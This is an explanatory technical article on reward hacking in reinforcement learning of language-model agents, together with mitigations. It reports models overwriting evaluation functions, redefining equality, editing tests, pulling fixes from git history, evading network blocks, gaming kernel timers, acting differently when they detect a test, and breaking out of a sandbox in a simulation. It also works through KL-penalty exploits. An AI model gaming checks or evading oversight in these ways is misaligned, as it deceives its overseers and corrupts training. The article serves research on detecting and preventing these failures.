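The computer is normally a sandbox, an isolated environment that the trainer resets to the same state before each rollout. A program called the harness gives the model its task and a list of tools, such as a command line and a file editor. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose its next command. The loop ends when the model submits its work or reaches a limit on tokens, turns or time. In most set-ups the verifier runs only then and gives one score for the whole sequence of steps.

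In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team describes how it builds such tasks from bug fixes on GitHub. It splits each fix into the change to the program and the change to its tests, then returns the repository to its state before the fix. The agent receives a description of the bug, and when it finishes, a script applies its changes, runs the tests and reports a pass or a fail. The score depends only on the final state of the repository, so a fix the agent copied from the project's website gets the same score as one it worked out itself.

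A policy can exploit weak tests without such access, because a wrong program can pass them. The exploits below depend on something else the policy can reach during the rollout.

### Grading code and tests

An agent can change the code that grades it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 had to write code that solves programming-contest problems. It replaced the evaluation function with one that always reported success, so a trivial program received a perfect score.

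The usual fix is to score the work with grading files that the agent hasn't touched. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents on a mixture of tasks, describes isolating the protected test files and restoring them, so an agent's edits can't affect the final score. This doesn't protect the process that runs the tests. Tests normally load the submitted code into the same program, where that code can change the results of their checks. On another METR task, o3 returned an object that redefined equality, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded. A grader can avoid this by converting the output to plain numbers or text and comparing it in a separate process.

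METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high, or at least 30 percent, on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 eventually hacked in every run of one of those tasks. The model could see the entire scoring function in the RE-Bench tasks. METR suggests that this made the function easier to bypass and prompted the model to consider bypassing it, though the RE-Bench tasks also use different harnesses and may be harder.

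With ordinary tasks, someone has to read the rollout to tell whether a pass was honest. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by changing the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. If the correct value of f(2) is 4, a "one-off" version has a test that requires 5, while a "conflicting" version has one test that requires 4 and another that requires 5. The researchers told the agents to follow the written instructions and leave the tests alone, so any pass counts as cheating.

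They made 349 such tasks from the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off versions and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9 percent of the one-off versions of 103 shorter contest problems. On the conflicting bug-fixing tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also redefined comparisons, wrote special cases for the tested inputs, and counted calls to a function so that the same input could give different results. These tasks can't be passed honestly, so the rates don't estimate how often the models cheat on tasks they can solve.

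Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only, which the researchers did by undoing any edits before scoring, restored that performance. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it left other ways of cheating available.

Instructions had a large effect in some settings. In *ImpossibleBench*, the strictest of four prompts cut GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting contest problems from 92 to 1 percent, and o3's from over 85 to 33 percent. METR had less success with o3 on a task about speeding up a training program. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces METR's figures, which show that o3 planned a hack in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt and in 95 percent when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. With 20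 runs per prompt, that is 16 runs versus 19, so the request may have made no difference. The strict prompt in *ImpossibleBench* may have worked better because it gave the model something to do instead of cheating, by telling it to stop and explain what was wrong with the tests.

### Stored answers and later versions

Many training tasks come from open-source projects whose developers have already published the fix. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task using information that the task's designers did not mean to provide and that a realistic setting would not contain.

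*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model trained for coding and other agent work, gives several examples. One agent had to fix a bug in the Python testing tool pytest. It installed a newer release and read the corrected source code. Another downloaded the latest version of the plotting library Matplotlib, and a third read the change history of the bug report it was working on.

An agent may be able to find the answer without the internet. In *Maco-RL*, one agent found the fix for a bug in the web framework Django by displaying a later change from the repository's Git history. Another copied the code it was supposed to write from a leftover build directory. The developers removed the revealing history, the leftover files, and any installed or parallel copies of the project.

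MiMo's developers made similar changes. They blocked network access, deleted all commits after the task's starting point, and cleared logs, compiled files and caches that could contain the solution. They then had a separate "hack agent" search the environments for leaks. It found many that neither their training runs nor their clean-up had revealed, and it found more after each round of repairs. They repeated the process until the agent found no working exploit in any environment. They also audited rollouts throughout training, since the policy might find exploits the hack agent had missed as it changed.

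The harness in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) goes further by making the environment read-only as well as blocking the network and pruning the history. This prevents the agent from tampering with anything, but also from testing a repair, so the design suits an investigation better than a training run.

A network block can also fail. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports that the model sometimes got around network restrictions during training and downloaded data that let it shortcut the task. The model tried this in about 0.05 percent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent. At that rate, a million episodes would include about 100 successes, and training could reinforce each one.

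The Qwen researchers measured which of these behaviours correlated with passing the tests. They had already removed later commits from the repositories and disabled the network for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review then labelled the steps in rollouts from their model Qwen-Turbo.

| Behaviour in the rollout | Share of rollouts (percent) | Share of those rollouts that passed (percent) |
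|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 100 | 60.0 |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1 | 56.6 |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0 | 51.6 |
| Tampering with tests | 3.7 | 47.3 |
| Tampering with the evaluation harness | 8.3 | 41.5 |
| Looking up a fix from outside | 7.0 | 61.7 |
| Retrieving a stored solution | 4.3 | 72.3 |

Rollouts with tampering had a lower pass rate, and rollouts that retrieved a solution had a higher one. The clean-up may have made the other shortcuts useless, but agents may also resort to tampering mostly on tasks they are already failing, and the table doesn't have enough information to distinguish these explanations. Not every labelled rollout is a hack, since programmers often have good reasons to look through a project's history.

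The researchers then added a filter for badly specified tasks and a monitor that checks how an agent reached its result. On three versions of SWE-bench, hacked solutions fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent, and clean solutions rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. If these rates add up to the overall score, that score fell from about 69 to 61 percent, so reporting it alone would have made the better model look worse.

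### Timers and other instruments

Some tasks reward speed, so the score depends on measured running time as well as a correct result. A common example is writing GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The verifier compares the kernel's output with that of a reference implementation, then times the kernel.

*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a flaw in how the benchmark KernelBench measured time. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at once, but the timer tracked only the main one. The policy learned to put work on other streams, so the timer stopped before that work was finished. Of 250 kernels produced by reinforcement learning, 82 exploited this flaw, giving an apparent overall speedup of 18 times. The developers fixed the flaw by making the timer wait for every stream to finish.

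Other kernels bypass the task. *Kevin* (2025) describes a policy that copied the reference implementation and was rewarded for a correct answer at the original speed. It also wrote faulty kernels that switched to the reference when they failed. The developers gave zero reward to any kernel containing the names of the reference library's modules, or the Python keywords "try", "except" or "pass". Such text checks are easy to add, but they also reject legitimate code that contains those words, and they catch only tricks that are already known. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists kernels that would need different checks, including one that copies the reference's output and one whose result the program never uses.

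*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) used run-time tests and a language model that reads code to check kernels that agents had optimized. These checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent of the total. The most common exploit, with 259 cases, was to calculate at lower numerical precision and convert the result back so that it passed validation. Another 134 submissions replaced the timing functions, 100 hid work on streams that the timer did not record, and 67 stored correct results during the correctness check and replayed them during timing. Lower precision is a legitimate way to speed up some programs, so whether it counts as an exploit depends on what the task specifies.

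### The rule that ends an attempt

Cheating also depends on when a rollout is allowed to end, since an agent that has run out of honest ideas can use any remaining submissions to cheat. In *ImpossibleBench*, an agent whose work failed the tests learned which ones had failed and could submit again, up to ten times. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the pass rate on the original bug-fixing tasks from 80 to 83 percent, but also raised cheating on the conflicting versions from 33 to 38 percent.

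Zhong and colleagues then let the agents end the attempt by reporting that the task needed human attention. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Performance on the original tasks fell slightly.

These models were already trained. Offering the same option to stop during training requires choosing a reward for it. If stopping earns 0, the same as failing, a policy loses nothing by trying to cheat first. If stopping earns 0.3, the policy does better by stopping on any task where its chance of success is below 30 percent, including tasks that are hard but possible. Rewarding only justified stops requires checking whether the task was impossible.

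### Exploits in production training

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because of signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed training from an earlier checkpoint and changed the environments.

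By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments. That figure includes broken and misconfigured tasks, so the share open to reward hacking was smaller. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so automated monitoring alone did not solve the problem.

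Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments it knew to be hackable, to study how this affected the model's wider behaviour. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward function and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The model from before this training and several public models misbehaved less. The experiment shows what a high concentration of hackable environments can do, but not how much a few of them matter in a large training mix.

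Once a monitor detects an exploit, the trainer has to decide what to do with the rollout. MiMo's developers set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero before computing advantages. Suppose that one of four rollouts solves the task, one hacks it and two fail. If the hack counts as a success, it and the honest solution are both 0.5 above the average reward. If the hack's reward is set to zero, the honest solution is 0.75 above the average and the hack is 0.25 below it. METR warns that penalizing detected hacks can also teach a policy to hack in ways the monitor misses, and recommends using detections to repair the scoring instead.

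Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) propose another approach in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, on Anthropic's alignment blog. They attach two adapters, small sets of extra weights, to the model and remove one after training. When the monitor flags a rollout, the update changes only the adapter that will be removed. The accompanying paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), adds training with only the other adapter, in a similar environment without exploits. Without this step, training would never directly optimize the model as people will use it. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, the method prevented hacks, including some that the monitors couldn't detect, and the models still learned the task.

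A hackable environment doesn't always produce much hacking. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, the gap between an insecure verifier's reward and a secure one's grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. The researchers could not produce high rates of hacking in any run they could afford, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the insecure verifier missed.

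### Cheating rates of finished models

The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for current agents in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent, compared with 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026) reports 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

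These rates were measured on finished models rather than during training, so a low rate could mean that the developer's training environments had few exploits, or that later training suppressed the behavior. The test also counts actions other than fooling a scorer. In an example Faisal describes, an agent assigned to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was still using.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. When a line was added telling the models that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. If this holds more widely, public benchmarks will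 underestimate how often such models cheat in use.

### Truncation, length penalties and format rewards

Some settings, such as the number of rollouts, change what training rewards even if the policy can't reach anything it shouldn't. An exploit that appears once in a thousand attempts has a 64 percent chance of appearing at least once in an update with 1,024 rollouts, and about a 6 percent chance in an update with 64. A higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, can also bring rare exploits into the batch. Some sampling settings make the estimated KL divergence negative, which distorts the KL penalty.

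Every rollout has a maximum length, and the trainer has to decide how to score responses that reach it. Many of these responses are cut off before the final answer, so a verifier gives them 0, which acts as a hidden length penalty. Suppose a careful derivation would be right 80 percent of the time if it could finish, but half of all attempts exceed the limit, whether or not they would have been correct. Its average reward is then 0.4, lower than the 0.45 for a quick guess that is right 45 percent of the time, so training favours guessing. With a higher limit, the same update rule would favour the derivation.

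Some trainers therefore leave truncated responses out of the update. The derivation in this example then keeps its average of 0.8, but the policy can now avoid a negative advantage for a wrong answer by running past the length limit. The reported reward can also be misleading, as in this illustration with 100 rollouts.

| | Correct | Wrong | Cut off | Average reward if cut-off responses score 0 | Average reward if they are left out |
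|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Later in training | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The policy solves no more problems than before, but the average over finished responses rises by a third. The change is visible only if the trainer also records how many responses reach the limit.

An explicit length penalty can reward a model more for giving up and guessing than for trying to solve the problem. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the penalty is 0.1 per 1,000 tokens. A solution that takes 6,000 tokens and is right half the time earns 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 on average. A guess that takes 100 tokens and is right 5 percent of the time earns 0.04. If the trainer applies the penalty only to correct responses, the long solution earns 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 on average and the guess about 0.05, so trying to solve the problem becomes the better strategy.

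Even a small length penalty can have a large effect in versions of GRPO that divide advantages by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards. If two correct responses of 100 and 300 tokens get rewards of 0.99 and 0.97, the standard deviation is 0.01 and their advantages are 1 and −1. One correct and one wrong response, with no length penalty, would get the same advantages. On problems the policy always solves, training therefore favors shorter responses as strongly as it favors correct ones on other problems. The way the loss averages over tokens can add a separate length bias.

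Format rewards give the policy credit for arranging its response in a certain way, such as placing its reasoning between two markers. They help the verifier find the answer, but the policy can get them without solving anything. Suppose the right format adds 0.2 to the reward and a correct answer adds 1, and the policy solves 2 percent of the problems. If the share of well-formatted responses rises from 50 to 100 percent, the average reward goes from 0.12 to 0.22 with no improvement at the task. When all the rollouts for a prompt are wrong, their rewards differ only by format, so format alone determines the update. Once every response has the right format, the bonus no longer affects the update.

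If the verifier checks only for the markers, an empty reasoning block also earns the bonus. Rewarding format only when the answer is also correct removes this incentive, but then a policy that solves almost nothing gets little help in learning the format. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a training reward that combines a format reward with the verdict of a deliberately leaky evaluator. The researchers report the pass rate under that evaluator separately, along with the pass rate under a strict evaluator not used in training, so readers can distinguish better formatting from better code.

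## The KL penalty: what it protects against, and how it can fail or be exploited itself

The KL penalty depends only on how much training has changed a response's probability, while reward models, judges and verifiers score the response's content. If training makes a sound answer and an exploit more likely by the same factor, the penalty reduces their rewards by the same amount.

Developers use the penalty partly to keep the policy close to text that reward models score most reliably. The penalty also preserves variety, which matters even when the reward is perfect. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. The paper cites losses of fluency and diversity in translation, summarization, dialogue and code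 generation. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for its reinforcement learning library, TRL, gives text full of exclamation marks or emojis as an extreme result of training on reward alone.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the penalized objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The policy that maximizes it multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by an exponential of the reward:

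$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the formula, take its logarithm and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

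The term $\beta\log Z$ is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose the reference policy has probability 0.20 of answering correctly, 0.05 of using an exploit that the verifier accepts, and 0.75 of giving a response that the verifier rejects. Accepted responses earn a reward of 1 and rejected ones earn 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor for accepted responses is $e^2 \approx 7.39$. The three weights are then 1.48, 0.37 and 0.75, and dividing by their sum of 2.60 gives probabilities of about 0.57, 0.14 and 0.29. The table repeats the calculation for other values of $\beta$.

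| $\beta$ | Correct | Exploit | Rejected | Divergence from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.0001 | 1.38 |

The exploit makes up one fifth of the responses that earn the reward in every row. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference, but it does not change the ratio of exploits to correct answers among those responses. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. Under this reading, an error that earns the reward supplies as much evidence as a correct answer.

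*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) states the general result that, if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the optimal policy for any positive $\beta$ has the same share of wrong answers among its accepted responses to each prompt as the reference policy. The paper uses this as a baseline, because real updates to a network that shares its weights across prompts depart from it.

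The result holds for each prompt separately, and an average over prompts can mislead. Suppose the verifier accepts half of the reference policy's responses to an easy prompt and 2 percent of its responses to a hard one, and that a tenth of the accepted responses to the easy prompt are wrong, compared with half for the hard prompt. Across both prompts, about 12 percent of accepted responses are wrong. If training raises acceptance to 100 percent on both prompts without changing the share of wrong answers among accepted responses to either, the overall share rises to 30 percent. It rises because the hard prompt, where cheating was already common, now supplies more of the accepted responses, but the change can look as if the policy has learned to cheat. In the small multiplication task that Li and colleagues study, this effect alone raises the overall share by 0.057.

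The optimal policy preserves the reference model's mix only among responses with equal rewards. Graded scores can therefore change the mix a great deal despite the penalty. If a reward model scores the exploit higher than the correct answer by $\Delta$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the exploit against the correct answer by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, the factor is about 148, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 37 to 1.

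By the same formula, with $\beta = 0.1$, a response that the reference policy writes a million times less often than another needs a reward 1.4 points higher to become equally common. A particular string of gibberish is usually far rarer than that, so the penalty works well against gibberish as long as rewards stay within a narrow range. It is much weaker against exploits that look like ordinary text, such as padding or flattery, because the reference policy already produces them fairly often.

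### What the penalty did in experiments

Gao and colleagues compared the penalty to early stopping because it made the gold score level off sooner without changing its value at any given divergence. They warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

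The wider gap fits the derivation. The optimal policy has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same KL divergence, so training with the penalty favors changes that raise the proxy reward most per nat. This helps only if those changes also raise the true reward.

Liu and colleagues' KL penalty also failed to prevent hacking. They tried weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with the Llama policy and their 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, and the hacking was similar at every weight. At the largest weight, the penalty for 10 nats of drift equaled one standard deviation of reward, so a heavier penalty might have stopped the hacking. But it would also have penalized genuine improvement more.

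Choosing the weight is difficult because the same $\beta$ can lead to very different divergences on different tasks. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture on controlling reinforcement learning, describes how the first RLHF work on language models handled this. Its developers chose a target divergence and adjusted $\beta$ after each update:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is the relative distance from the target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the divergence is too high, $\beta$ grows by up to 2 percent per update, and if it is too low, $\beta$ shrinks. This makes runs easier to compare, because they end up at about the same divergence. But the target is still a budget that the policy can use for an exploit as easily as for a better answer. Later developers mostly returned to a small fixed $\beta$, or to none.

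### Rare responses with enormous rewards

A small divergence can come with a large change in reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study reward models with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. If the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any reward, however high, and any divergence, however small, some policy exceeds that reward while staying within that divergence.

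Suppose the probability that a response from the reference policy has a reward above $t$ is $t^{-2}$. A reward above one million then has a probability of $q = 10^{-12}$. A new policy behaves like the reference policy except that it moves $\alpha = 0.1$ percent of its probability to these responses. The average reward rises by at least $0.001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}000$. The divergence is approximately

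$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{q} = 0.001 \times \log(10^9) \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.002, which is negligible compared with a gain of 1,000. The other 99.9 percent of responses are only as good as before, so if the enormous rewards come from errors, training has achieved almost nothing of value. More extreme rewards can raise the average further with an even smaller penalty. Moving 0.001 percent of the probability to responses with rewards above one billion adds at least 10,000 to the average, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats.

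With a light-tailed reward, the same change produces a much larger KL divergence. If the probability of a reward above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, moving 0.1 percent of the probability to rewards above one million produces a KL divergence of about 1,000 nats instead of 0.02.

A reward of 0 or 1 is immune to this problem, because moving 0.1 percent of the probability can add at most 0.001 to the average. More generally, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a KL of 0.02 nats allows a gain of at most 0.1. The bounded reward that Fu and colleagues use for RLHF has the same protection. Both are still vulnerable to ordinary accepted errors, as the one-fifth example shows. Kwa and colleagues add that bounding can itself distort the goal. For example, if a stock-trading agent's reward stopped rising or falling beyond some limit,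 the agent would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

They also tested two real reward models for heavy tails, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, called Starling, with 7 billion. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, Starling's scores were close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. On random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked light-tailed, while Starling's were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence in 1 percent of its responses would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the Llama model and gain less than 0.03 in reward.

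This search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and other reward models may still have heavy-tailed scores. Even with heavy-tailed scores, the theorem shows only that a harmful policy exists near the reference. Training might not find it, because a policy learns from the responses it samples and would almost never sample one with a probability of one in a trillion.

Light tails do not guarantee a good outcome either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is unbounded, then relaxing the penalty raises the true reward without limit. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors are not independent, since features that mistakenly raise a reward model's score may also make responses worse.

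### Two estimators and two placements

No trainer can compute the exact divergence, because that would require adding up terms for every possible response. Trainers estimate it from the tokens that the policy samples. Let $u$ be the reference policy's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's own probability for it. Two common estimators, known as k1 and k3, are

$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u.$$

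The trainer adds up the estimates for all the tokens in a response. Here is a case with only two possible tokens.

| Sampled token | Policy's probability | Reference's probability | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.47 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Both estimators average to the true divergence of 0.22 nats. The k1 estimate is negative whenever the sampled token is less likely under the policy than under the reference policy. The k3 estimate is never negative and usually varies less, so many developers prefer it.

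Training depends on the gradient of the divergence, meaning how the divergence changes with the network's weights, and an accurate estimate of the divergence can still give the wrong gradient. For any estimator $k$ of a whole response's divergence,

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[k] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)].$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[\nabla k]$ accounts for the change in the estimate for a given response, and $\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$ accounts for the change in how often the policy samples each response. Some trainers add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it, which gives only the first term, while others subtract it from the reward as a constant, which gives only the second.

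For k1 in the loss, the expected gradient is zero. The reference policy's probabilities do not depend on the weights being trained, so $\nabla k_1 = \nabla\log\pi_\theta$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta] = \sum_y \pi_\theta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta = \sum_y \nabla\pi_\theta = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

In the two-token example, the trainer lowers the probability of whichever token it samples, by the same amount for A and B. Each is sampled half the time, so the changes cancel on average. The reference policy has no influence on the result, and the supposed penalty only adds noise. Since this term averages to zero, the other term is the whole gradient, which is why subtracting k1 from the reward is correct.

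Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that k3 in the loss restrains the policy, but with a different divergence. Its expected gradient is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, with the two policies in reversed positions. For a response that consists of a single choice, the optimum becomes

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)},$$

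where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.5$, this gives about 0.55 for the correct answer, 0.14 for the exploit and 0.32 for rejected responses. The exploit's share of accepted responses is still one fifth, because responses with equal rewards have the same denominator. For responses of many tokens, Tang and Munos find that the gradient no longer matches any divergence between whole responses.

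If the trainer subtracts k3, an estimate of the KL divergence, from the reward, the gradient contains the correct term plus an unwanted one. In the single-choice case, the unwanted term pushes the policy to increase the reversed divergence (the KL divergence with the policy and reference model swapped), whereas using k3 in the loss pushes the policy to decrease it.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems, with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1.

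| Estimator | Placement | Expected gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| k3 | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| k3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, some Qwen runs and most Llama runs became unstable, and the stable Qwen runs performed about as well as runs without a penalty, as expected from the zero gradient. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every value of $\beta$. The other two combinations were stable, and k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, its average relative advantage was 6 percent for Qwen and 16 percent for Llama on mathematics, and 19 percent for Qwen and 4 percent for Llama on college science questions outside the training domain. In both stable combinations, smaller values of $\beta$ led to higher accuracy. Shah and colleagues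 used a verifier that they treated as correct, so these results concern stability and accuracy rather than reward hacking.

The placement matters for hacking because a paper can report a nonzero $\beta$ even though its code applies no effective penalty. Tang and Munos write that such errors may affect two widely used open-source projects, TRL and Open Instruct, and the published pseudocode for GRPO. The value of $\beta$ alone is therefore weak evidence of how strongly a run held the policy to the reference.

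*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects k3 in the loss by multiplying the estimate by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability during sampling. If the policy hasn't changed since sampling, this ratio is 1 and the estimate keeps its value. But the ratio depends on the policy's parameters, so differentiating it supplies the missing part of the gradient. The correction also removes a source of instability. If the reference policy gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the current policy gives it 0.0001, the uncorrected gradient scales that token's contribution by about 1,000.

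### When the penalty becomes a reward

Subtracting k1 from the reward gives the correct gradient, but the policy can exploit this penalty. The total reward is the task reward minus $\beta$ times the estimated divergence, so a negative estimate adds to the reward. When the trainer samples directly from the policy, the estimates average to the true divergence, which can't be negative. But the average can be negative if the sampler changes the policy's probabilities before choosing a token while the penalty uses the unchanged ones.

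A forced minimum length is one such case. Until the response reaches that length, the sampler refuses to choose the end-of-text token, which would finish it, and chooses among the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the reference policy gives almost no probability to ending the text at this stage. The policy can give 87.5 percent to the end-of-text token and divide every other token's probability by 8. A token with a probability of 0.40 under the reference policy then has a probability of 0.05 under the policy. Each sampled token has

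$$k_1 = \log\frac{0.05}{0.40} = -\log 8 \approx -2.08.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gains 0.208 per token. Over 200 tokens, the bonus is about 42, compared with 1 for solving the task. The sampler still chooses exactly as it would from the reference policy, because dividing all the permitted probabilities by 8 leaves their proportions the same. If the policy gives 99.9 percent to the end-of-text token, the bonus rises to about 138, and it has no upper limit.

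The exploit therefore requires a high probability for the end-of-text token and low probabilities for all the others. One version of the Hugging Face FAQ describes the reverse, with a very low probability for the end-of-text token. That can't work, because if the reference policy gives 1 percent to ending the text and the policy gives 0, the policy has slightly more probability left for the other tokens, and the average estimate is slightly positive. A forum thread, *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, quotes another version of the FAQ that describes the exploit correctly.

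Top-$k$ sampling, which chooses only among the $k$ most probable tokens, can be exploited in a similar way. Suppose $k$ is 2 and the reference policy gives the two leading tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. The policy can lower these to 0.06 and 0.03 and spread the remaining 0.91 thinly over thousands of other tokens. The sampler still chooses only the two leading tokens, in the same proportions, but each now has a KL estimate of $-\log 10 \approx -2.3$. The version of the FAQ in the forum thread also lists padding, the filler tokens added to short responses so that all responses in a batch have equal length. If the penalty counts these tokens, the policy can earn a bonus by making them improbable.

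Hugging Face writes in its FAQ that exploiting such a bug can be much easier than learning the task, but gives no measurements. The calculation above gives the size of the reward but not how quickly training finds it. As with any reward, only differences in the bonus between rollouts affect the update.

These cases are easier to detect than most exploits because a true divergence can't be negative. A k1 average slightly below zero can be due to chance when the policy has barely moved, but one that keeps falling indicates that the sampler and the penalty are using different probabilities. The trainer also needs to record the task reward separately, since the total can rise while the task reward stays the same.

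Hugging Face recommends sampling directly from the policy, with no minimum length and no top-$k$ or top-$p$ cut-off (top-$p$ keeps only the most probable tokens up to a chosen total probability). *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the cut-off to avoid training on extremely improbable tokens, but it records which tokens the sampler excluded and excludes the same ones when computing the policy's probabilities in training. This was introduced to stabilize the updates, but if the penalty uses the same adjusted probabilities, it also closes this loophole, because lowering the probabilities of all the permitted tokens together no longer changes the estimate.

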